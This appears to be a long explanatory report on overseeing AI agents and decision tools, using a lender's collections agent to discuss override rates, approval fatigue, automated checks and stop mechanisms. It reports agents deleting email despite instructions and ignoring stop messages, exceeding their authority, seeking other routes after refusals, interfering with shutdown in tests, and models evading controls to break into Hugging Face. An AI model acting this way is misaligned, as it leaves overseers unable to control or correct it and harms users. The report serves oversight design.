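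Angelova and colleagues could measure the judges' skill because the judges had one legal objective, to release most defendants while preventing missed court dates and new arrests. A judge who also cared about, say, keeping a parent with their children might look unskilled by this measure. Such preferences probably do not explain most of the gap, because the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. This problem matters more in a benefits office, where an officer may be right to consider hardship that a fraud score leaves out.

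### When overrides make decisions less fair

An average override rate can also hide unequal treatment. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the risk tool's recommendations. It rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%.

The judges also overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Albright found that a recommendation against money bail made a lenient decision 17.5 percentage points more likely for white defendants and 9.4 points more likely for Black defendants. Before the change, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail at similar rates. Most of the new gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendations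 less often, not because individual judges treated their own Black and white defendants differently.

If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to receive lenient bail, because they had higher risk scores on average. Overrides widened the gap to 9.3 points. These figures don't show whether the scores themselves were fair, since the scores depended on records such as earlier convictions.

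A lender should calculate separate override rates for different groups of applicants, and for changes to approval and changes to refusal. Suppose underwriters override 10% of recommendations for men and 10% for women. If they mostly turn refusals into approvals for men and approvals into refusals for women, the equal rates hide a serious disparity in favor of men.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination shows that the same willingness to follow a tool can have different effects. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people add up numbers under time pressure and decide how much borrowed money to return. They used the results to train models that predicted which "applicants" would perform well. Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany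 each chose between 12 pairs of applicants, and earned money based on how the applicants they chose performed.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality, favouring men and Germans, and the rest got advice from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still equally likely to follow either system.

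Human oversight did not stop the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants used their overrides to favour the applicants they already preferred. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. In its summary of the research, the EU Policy Lab (2025) warns that human oversight alone may even perpetuate discrimination.

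The experiment shows that people can have the power to override without knowing what to use it for. In later interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. The experiment cannot show how much discrimination occurs in real offices, because choosing between strangers for a few euros is very different from hiring a colleague.

### What makes an override worth having?

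The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (standardised difference −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

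This makes sense because, as a tool improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly change. The same reviewer therefore does less good and eventually does harm. The experiments all date from before mid-2023, and today's tools are much stronger, so a person with the same information as the tool will often have little to add.

A person who is less accurate than the tool overall can still be useful. The child-welfare staff could hear the caller, and the best judges made good use of facts the algorithm did not consider. An underwriter who phones an applicant and learns that a missed payment was the bank's mistake has a good reason to override, even if the tool is better at predicting defaults in general. Merely feeling uneasy about the same file is probably not a good reason.

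A reviewer may also be worth more than results from an average month suggest. If an underwriter adds a few errors while the tool works normally but notices when a faulty data feed sets every applicant's income to zero, the lender may gladly accept the added errors. The lender should test for that ability with seeded errors that imitate a breakdown, because reviewers who rarely find anything wrong may not notice a real one.

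For ordinary cases, the lender can use second reviews to learn which overrides help. Suppose reviewers support 85% of the overrides that point to errors or outdated information in the data, but only 30% of those that give no specific fact. Banning the second group would reduce errors, but it would also take away some of the underwriters' authority and perhaps the "meaningful human involvement" described in UK law. The lender could instead ask a colleague to review these files before the decision goes out, whether the underwriter wants to approve or refuse the loan.

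## When should an agent pause, and whom should it ask?

Unlike the underwriter, who sees every loan application, the collections agent works alone until it reaches a pause point. Every pause takes somebody's time and adds to approval fatigue, so the lender should put pauses where a person's answer is likely to prevent real harm.

### Four kinds of pause point

IMDA recommends asking for human approval in four situations. The right-hand column applies them to the lender.

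| Kind of pause | IMDA's examples | For the collections agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data; actions that may create legal liability | Cancelling a repayment plan |
| Irreversible | Deleting data permanently; sending messages; making payments | Taking a payment above £200 |
| Atypical | Opening a database outside the agent's work | Writing to the same borrower three times in a day |
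| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user chose | A team leader wants to see every plan longer than two years |

The lender can list high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance. Pausing for atypical behaviour can catch actions nobody thought to list, but it requires monitoring software that can distinguish normal behaviour from abnormal, and that software will raise some false alarms. User-defined pauses work only if users understand what they are setting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a software background write rules about everyday consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. A team leader can probably answer "May it spend money?" more reliably than a question about a named software tool.

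The Chinese technology company Tencent contributed an example to the IMDA framework. Its engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that plans, writes, tests and deploys code. CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts until the session ends. It also needs approval for network requests and for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing files to wiping a database. Outside tools have their own rules (allow, ask or deny), and a newly connected tool server must first pass a trust check.

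Users can loosen these defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project that touches live systems. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. If a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks riskier, CodeBuddy requires new approval.

The weak point is that approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. One careless click can therefore cover months of use, with only the check for suspicious commands as a safeguard. Approvals that expire require more clicks but limit the damage. Tencent does not report how many dangerous commands its engineers reject.

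### Plans, actions, batches and audits

Suppose the collections agent is handling 60 borrowers who have missed an instalment. A supervisor could review its work at any of four points.

| Form of review | When it happens | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Before work starts | A misunderstood goal or a wrong method | Steps that depart from the plan |
| Action approval | Just before one step | A wrong amount or recipient | Harm that builds up over many small steps |
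| Batch review | After a unit of work, before it takes effect | Odd ones out and repeated errors | Anything the agent could not hold back |
| After-the-fact audit | Once the changes are live | Patterns over weeks | The chance to prevent the first errors |

Approving a plan takes little time, because the supervisor reads one page instead of 60 letters. If the agent proposes final demands for everyone, the supervisor can see that it has misinterpreted the lender's policy. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan, which is often more useful than only letting them approve or reject it.

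However, an agent may depart from its plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. These developers relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed finished work, as if it recorded what the agent had done. The lender should therefore have ordinary software compare the approved plan with the log of actions and flag any difference.

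Batch review suits the letters themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so people can judge related actions side by side. A demand for £4,100 stands out among 59 demands for about £400, but might look unremarkable alone. The lender has to hold the letters in an outbox until the supervisor has looked at them, because reviewing letters already sent would only be an audit.

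### Why pauses belong in permissions

A payment tool with a built-in £200 limit can hold any larger payment until a supervisor approves it. Unlike an instruction to ask first, this works even when the agent fails to notice that a payment needs approval.

Agents seem to ask less often than their stated judgement suggests. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 48 short scenarios in two forms. In one, the model saw a proposed action and chose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In the other, it had to do the task itself with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when it was doing the task, and the largest fall was from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The two forms differed in several ways, and the second never mentioned permission, so the experiment does not identify the cause.

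Clear instructions helped a great deal. When a written rule settled what to do, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice 97–100% of the time, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. An explicit rule in the prompt is therefore worth having. But the test cases were short and artificial, and such a rule may be less reliable at the end of a long session or when a borrower's email contains misleading instructions. A lock on the payment tool will still work in those situations.

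The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computations. By default, the agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need confirmation to submit a computation or write anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because writing there could change their own permission settings. The lender should likewise keep the £200 limit in the payment system, where the agent cannot edit it.

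*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that an agent can respect every permission and still exceed its task, for example by writing to all borrowers when the supervisor meant only those at one branch. It adds that when an action is refused, agents look for another way to do it. The lender should therefore make the agent pause before specific results, such as money leaving a borrower's account, whichever tool it uses.

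### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a software company's agent wants to run a command. Let *p* be the chance that the command is wrong, *L* the loss if it runs, *h* the reviewer's hit rate and *c* the cost of asking. Without a pause, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the company pays *c* and still bears the losses that the reviewer misses, *p* × *L* × (1 − *h*). The pause is therefore worth its cost when:

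*p* × *L* × *h* > *c*

Take *p* as 1%, *L* as $5,000 and *c* as $4, which is about three minutes of an engineer's time at $80 an hour.

| Reviewer's hit rate | Expected saving | Saving minus the $4 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $45.00 | $41.00 |
| 13.6% | $6.80 | $2.80 |
| 5% | $2.50 | −$1.50 |

Whether a pause saves money depends on who answers and how alert they are. In this example, it does so only if the reviewer's hit rate is above 8%. Rejecting sound commands also costs money. If the reviewer rejects 5% of them and each rejection wastes $20, the saving falls by about another dollar.

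The hit rate depends partly on how often the agent asks, so adding pauses can make the existing ones less useful. Suppose ten commands a day carry the risk above. Reviewing them saves $85 if they come first, when the reviewer catches 17% of errors, but only $25 if they come after fifty trivial requests, when the reviewer catches 5%. The trivial requests therefore cost $60 in additional missed errors, plus $200 in time.

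The company should estimate *p* from audited samples of the agent's work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses similar reasoning to decide when a weaker model should hand a task to a stronger one, based on the weaker model's estimate of its own chance of success. In simulations, the method failed when that estimate was inaccurate. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $5,000 as equal to a certain loss of $50. That is reasonable for a company that runs thousands of commands, but not for an action that could bankrupt it.

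### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The two lower hit rates in the table come from research on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, an automated check by a language model replaces most requests for approval and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

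Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this check with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

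The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Person rejected it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
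| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both the check and human approval would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 that the check missed. In this setting, asking an ordinary user to approve everything the check let through would have added very little.

People also did worse as they handled more requests. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's performance stayed level. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue so far. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking through fastest from the start.

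Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in customers letting it run longer. The setting was also artificial, since testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A developer responsible for a live database would probably look harder, at least at first. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so we can't calculate how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

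The automated check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users could choose their mode and a language model graded the harm.

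In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of single requests. Part of the reason must be that a plan can be wrong in many ways, or not to the user's taste, while most single commands are harmless. A rejection rate, like an override rate, does not measure how many errors people catch. But the higher rate for plans suggests that people read them, and a supervisor's limited attention is probably better spent on plans than on single requests.

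For routine actions, the lender could do the same and let an automated check decide, with people reviewing only plans and a few serious actions. It would need to test the check on its own cases, since a model that can recognise a dangerous shell command may be unable to judge a repayment plan. It would also need to limit how many times the check can block the agent before a person steps in. Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running with nobody to ask, it ends the process.

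### How experienced users oversee agents

People who use agents a lot approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between a person's messages.)

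Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve every step also have less need to interrupt.

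The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in summer 2025 rarely watched their agents work. They did most of their oversight beforehand, by setting limits (such as a list of things the agent must never delete) and planning the task with the agent, and afterwards, by reviewing the results. While the agent was running, they mostly relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Some found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it.

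The participants divided work into small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less need to watch. They also took shortcuts, such as relying on test results, because reading everything would have cancelled out the time saved. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so people with longer tasks or fewer resources may behave differently.

People who check an agent's output carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review cannot make up for a careless approval, because an action such as reading a password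 file may leave no trace in the code.

Awareness of the dangers did not help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without close review. They may be more careful people, but having something concrete to check may also help. The percentages are rough because volunteers reported their own behavior.

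### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues build on Bainbridge's point about fading skills to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and doubting what they read, and they need those skills to oversee it. They begin to approve the agent's accounts because the writing is fluent. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens scrutiny further.

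Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but point out that no screen design can cure exhaustion at the end of a long shift. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the ratings of worn-out people could make agents worse.

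The evidence is strongest for fatigue within a session. The fall from 17% to 5% fits it, and participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. A product that offers "always allow" after the tenth approval may therefore turn a tired user's approval into a permanent rule. Lasting loss of ability is less certain because the colonoscopy studies conflict. The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

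Anthropic's data on experienced users show that people adapt, but nobody has demonstrated that they catch more errors as a result. Automated checks may add to the strain by leaving the supervisor only the difficult cases. The lender can reduce the strain by giving supervisors breaks and rotating them between approvals and unaided casework. Mitchell and colleagues note that such measures keep working even when a person's judgement has slipped, because they don't depend on the person noticing the slip.

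### What an approval request should contain

Many requests do not tell people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the actions had gone through on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports involved both.)

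IMDA advises sending short requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could recover from the action. For the lender, a request might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Take £640 from borrower 3318 on 3 June |
| Reason for the pause | Above the £200 limit; borrower's last message mentions a funeral |
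| Effect | Arrears fall from £910 to £270 |
| Can the lender undo it? | Refund takes up to five days; the borrower's bank may charge fees meanwhile |
| Evidence | Borrower's message, loan agreement, payment history |
| Choices | Approve; change the amount or date; refuse; pass to the bereavement team |
| Deadline and default | One hour, then refuse and freeze the account |

The lender's own systems should fill in the amounts and dates from its records. If the agent writes the whole request, a misunderstanding will appear in both the action and the explanation, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

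People often need more than a yes button to answer an agent. When Pochampally answered agents' questions with a fixed approval, the action followed 97.5% of simple permission questions, 65% of questions that offered an alternative, and 33% of questions about timing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing tools that let people approve, edit or reject an action, and others that let them attach comments. Editing would let the lender's supervisor move the payment to July without starting the case again.

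For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring the person to write a justification before approving or rejecting. As with a scoring tool, approvals need a justification as much as rejections do.

### Who answers, and by when

Requests should go to whoever has the knowledge and authority to decide them. A payments supervisor can approve an unusual amount, but the bereavement team should decide what happens to a grieving borrower. Mitchell and colleagues advise against letting people approve requests they would benefit from, which rules out a team leader who has a target for money collected. Each role also needs a named deputy.

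The lender can set deadlines by how long an action can wait without harming the borrower. For the £640 payment, the supervisor might have 30 minutes before the request moves to a deputy, who has another 30. If neither answers, the software refuses the request. IMDA recommends refusal by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

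A refusal can also do harm. If the agent stops dealing with the account because no supervisor is available, but the lender's other software keeps adding late fees, the borrower's debt grows. The default should therefore be to freeze fees and letters on that account until somebody reviews it. The agent should not resend a refused request unless something has changed, because repeated requests will fill the queue and a tired reviewer may eventually approve one.

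None of this works without enough people. The lender can estimate how many it needs on duty:

people = requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ (60 × share of their time spent answering)

Suppose the agent takes 900 actions a day and 120 of them need approval, which is 15 an hour over an eight-hour day. At three minutes each, they take up 45 minutes of every hour. One person could apparently manage, but requests arrive in clumps. If they arrive at random and vary widely in difficulty, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait for one person, where *t* is the time per request and *u* is the share of the hour in use:

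average wait = *t* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

With *u* at 75%, the average wait is nine minutes. If requests rise by a fifth, to 18 an hour, *u* reaches 90% and the average wait triples to 27 minutes, which means many requests would miss a 30-minute deadline. Two people sharing the original queue would cut the average wait to about 30 seconds. The first formula also leads to two people if each is expected to spend half their time answering, since it gives 1.5, which rounds up to two.

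Those two people would still each answer 60 requests a day, and Anthropic's testers did worst after fifty. The threshold may be different for loan payments, but the lender should try to reduce requests before it hires anyone. It could combine related payments into one batch or let an automated check handle the smaller ones. Covering the queue day and night would take 336 hours a week, or nearly ten full-time staff before allowing for holidays. Holding overnight requests until morning is much cheaper, if the borrower can safely wait.

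### Testing the pauses and the people

The lender should first test the rule that holds payments over £200. It can have the agent attempt a £201 payment in a test account and check that the payment tool holds it. Because the rule is fixed, a single failure means something is broken.

The lender needs to test the escalation route with drills. It can send test requests at lunchtime, just before closing and while the first supervisor is away, then record how many get an answer within the deadline. It should deliberately let some expire to confirm that the software refuses and freezes the account.

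To measure whether supervisors catch errors, the lender can put seeded errors among the real requests, with the same safeguards as for copilot drafts. Some should come early in a shift and some late, in random order. Randomizing the order would avoid the doubt about fast clickers in Anthropic's experiment. The lender would need about 100 seeded requests in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 17% to 5%. It should also score sound requests to measure false alarms. It can then use the measured hit rate in the cost rule instead of the guess.

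The remaining question is whether the agent asks when no fixed rule makes it stop. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in most tasks, which agents would discover only as they worked, and provided a simulated colleague who could supply them. The best model on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.7% within three attempts when it had all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On the programming tasks, it fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. Newer models may do better, but the test remains useful because it penalises both silence and pestering. Its score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

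precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = missing facts the agent obtained ÷ all missing facts

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that obtains four of five missing facts by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80%. If four of those questions were relevant, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

An agent can have the facts it needs and still lack permission to act. The collections agent, for example, may know exactly how much a borrower owes but have no authority to take it. *DelegationBench* tests permission with pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether the user can undo a deletion. These pairs can reveal failures that a simple score for agreement with human judges would miss. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that agreed with the judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but it changed its answer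 in only 9 of 48 pairs. Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they had asked first.

The lender can write its own pairs of test cases, such as two accounts that are identical except that one has a message about a funeral. It should run the agent with working tools in a sealed copy of its systems, because the agent's own description of what it would do may be too flattering. Suppose there are 40 pairs, and the agent asks in 30 of the cases where it should and 10 of those where it shouldn't. Its precision and recall are both 75%. But it may have asked only in the right case in as few as 20 pairs, because all ten unnecessary questions could fall in pairs where it also asked correctly. Reading those ten cases may show that one word, such as "late", makes the agent stop every time.

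## How is a stop mechanism for an agent built and tested?

A pause point works only where somebody foresaw the need for one. If the collections agent does something nobody expected, or keeps running because a pause point has failed, the lender must be able to halt it without relying on it to stop itself. The agent processes "stop" typed into the chat window as more text to interpret, and may act on it late, wrongly or not at all. A stop mechanism therefore works on things outside the agent, such as the computer it runs on, the tools it uses and the credentials it uses to access other systems.

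### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting messages anyway. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue as saying, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped it there.

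The main inbox was probably too big for the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a long session can fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. The software then compresses the earlier conversation to make room, a process called compaction. Yue said the agent lost the instruction to seek approval during compaction, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). She had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files beforehand, and wondered whether she had missed one.

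All of these accounts rest on Yue's own posts, and they differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives "hundreds". The AI Incident Database records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. Compaction explains how the agent lost the instruction to wait, but not why it ignored later messages telling it to stop.

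A typed message can fail to stop an agent. The agent may not read the message until the current step is over, or may give more weight to an earlier instruction. If it has handed work to other agents, they may carry on after it stops. In some laboratory tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Yue had a stop mechanism, but she had to reach the machine to use it. The lender's supervisors need one they can use from wherever they are on duty. The lender should also test its agent on a full-sized workload, because a small test inbox may never fill the context window.

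### Pause, orderly stop or immediate cut-off

The lender also has to decide how abruptly to halt the agent.

| Type of stop | What happens | When it is safer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent takes no new actions but keeps its place in the task | The alarm may be false, or the supervisor needs time to look | Waiting cases may miss a deadline |
| Orderly stop | Software completes or reverses the transaction in hand, then closes the agent down | Interrupting a step would do more damage than letting it finish | The agent's work continues for a few more seconds |
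| Immediate cut-off | Every tool refuses the agent at once, and the lender ends its programs | The agent is leaking data, or an attacker is directing it | Some transactions stay half finished |

Whether to stop an agent in an orderly way or cut it off immediately depends on whether its next few actions or an interrupted transaction would do more harm. If the agent is sending reminders a week early, an orderly stop is better, because one more early reminder does less harm than a payment that leaves a borrower's account and never reaches the loan. If the agent is copying borrowers' files to a stranger, the lender should cut it off and repair the ledger later. A supervisor who can't tell which kind of fault it is can pause the agent first, as long as the pause blocks its tools instead of just asking it to wait.

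The lender can also treat each tool differently. It might cut off email and outside websites immediately but let a ledger entry already in progress finish. Ordinary software should complete that entry, because the supervisor no longer trusts the agent's judgement.

### Noticing the fault and deciding to stop

**Detection** should use records the agent cannot write to, because its own reports may hide a failure. Useful signals include payments per minute, total money moved in an hour, letters per borrower, repeated errors from one tool, and complaints. Some of these can trigger a pause automatically. The collections agent takes 900 actions in an eight-hour day, or about two a minute, so thirty in one minute is enough reason to pause it before anyone knows the cause.

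Whoever is on duty must have the authority to stop the agent without first calling a manager, and the lender should put this in writing. It should also treat an honest false alarm as a normal part of running the agent, since a supervisor who expects a reprimand will wait for more evidence while the agent keeps working.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a sensible default for doubtful cases, which is to pause. When monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Half an hour would be too long for the lender if its agent were running fast, because at two actions a second it would take 3,600 actions in that time. Since most borrowers'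 cases can wait an hour, the lender can pause first and investigate afterwards.

### Halting the agent and everything it started

The best place to **halt new actions** is a gateway, software that every request from the agent to a tool must pass through. If the gateway blocks all requests, it doesn't matter whether the agent has correctly interpreted the instruction to stop. The lender should also end the agent's program, but that may not be enough, because the agent may have written a script that now runs separately, and many servers automatically restart programs that stop running.

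**Withdrawing credentials** stops the agent from bypassing the gateway. A credential may be a password, a key or a token, which is a temporary pass that another system accepts. Disabling the agent's account does not necessarily cancel tokens it already holds, so a one-hour token may keep working until it expires. The lender can issue tokens that expire within minutes, or have the payment system check with the gateway before each payment. The agent also needs its own credentials. If it uses a supervisor's login, withdrawing that login also locks out the supervisor, who has to clean up.

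**Sub-agents and queued jobs** are easy to forget. IMDA describes three common ways to combine agents, and stopping an agent can leave something different running in each. When agents work in sequence, a stopped agent may already have passed its output to the next. When a supervising agent calls on specialists, they may finish their tasks after it stops. In a "swarm", agents work simultaneously and hand tasks to each other, so there may be no central agent to halt.

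The lender can deal with all three by giving each piece of work a job number, which every sub-agent, message and scheduled task inherits. The stop then applies to everything with that number. It should also cover letters in the outbox, payments due to go out overnight, and automatic retries. Otherwise, the supervisor might stop the agent at four in the afternoon and find that it has taken 50 payments by morning.

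### Cleaning up

The first job after a stop is to find **half-finished transactions**. To make this possible, the payment software can record each step before taking it and mark it complete afterwards, so any entry without a completion mark needs attention. Within one database, the software can usually guarantee that a change happens completely or not at all. A loan payment involves both the borrower's bank and the lender's ledger, so no single database can give that guarantee.

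Suppose the lender asked the bank for £180 and the stop came before the bank replied. If the lender asks again, it may take the money twice. If it does nothing, the borrower may have paid without being credited. To avoid both problems, the lender can put a unique reference on every request and have the bank refuse a second request with the same reference. The lender can then safely repeat the request, or use the reference to ask what happened to the first one.

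The next step is **rollback**, which means undoing what the agent has already done. Some actions have an exact reverse, such as changing an address in the lender's own records. Others need compensation, such as a refund and a letter of apology. A few, such as showing one borrower's file to another, have no remedy that restores the original position. When the lender rates the reversibility of its agent's actions before launch, it should also write and test the reversing step for each action that has one.

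When one error has led to others, the order of the corrections matters. If the agent credited a payment to the wrong account, added a late fee, sent a demand and cancelled the repayment plan, the lender should generally work backwards, first reinstating the plan, then withdrawing the demand in writing, removing the fee and moving the payment. It also has to check whether anyone has changed the same records since. If a clerk has already refunded the fee, refunding it again would give the borrower the money twice.

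Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would erase legitimate work along with the errors. If the fault began at eleven in the morning, the restored copy would lack every payment borrowers had made since the backup. Restoration is a last resort for records so badly damaged that the lender cannot correct them one by one, and somebody then has to re-enter the missing work.

Before anyone starts repairs, the lender should save the agent's instructions, its working memory, the model version, all requests to tools, and the times of the alarm, the decision and the halt. Switching off a machine can destroy the working memory, so the agent should copy it elsewhere as it runs. The copies should be kept in storage where the agent can add records but not alter them.

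### Deciding when to restart

The pressure to restart begins almost immediately, because unanswered letters pile up. The lender should therefore set its conditions in advance:

- Investigators know the cause, or the lender has removed every permission that could have contributed.
- Staff have settled all unfinished transactions and contacted the borrowers affected.
- The fault no longer appears when testers repeat the same circumstances in a sealed copy.
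- Somebody who is not responsible for the backlog has approved the restart.

The agent can then restart with new credentials and a small share of the cases. Restarting it on all the cases at once would put every borrower at risk again if the diagnosis was wrong.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models evaded the controls on them and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI first paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs individually, resumed some under tighter controls and required further changes to others.

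### How many actions happen before the stop?

The number of actions an agent can take before it stops is:

actions before the stop = actions per second × (seconds to detect + seconds to decide + seconds to halt)

Suppose a fault makes the collections agent repeat itself at two actions a second. Monitoring takes 120 seconds to raise the alarm, the supervisor takes 60 seconds to decide, and the system takes 35 seconds to halt. The total delay is 215 seconds, so the agent takes 430 actions before it stops, nearly half as many as it normally takes in a day.

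The formula also shows where an improvement would help most.

| Change | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|
| No change | 430 |
| Halt instantly instead of in 35 seconds | 360 |
| Let software stop the agent as soon as the alarm sounds | 310 |
| Detect the fault in 30 seconds instead of 120 | 250 |
| Limit the agent to 11 actions a minute | 39 |

A faster stop button helps least here, though it is the easiest part for suppliers to advertise. Limiting the agent to 11 actions a minute helps most, and would hardly affect ordinary work because the limit is almost six times the agent's average rate.

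The lender should use pessimistic figures in the formula, because its supervisor may decide in 60 seconds at a desk but need ten minutes on a train. It should also count every copy of the agent, since five copies with the same fault would take 2,150 actions. If only one action in ten is wrong, one copy's 430 actions include about 43 errors, but staff may have to check all 430 to find them.

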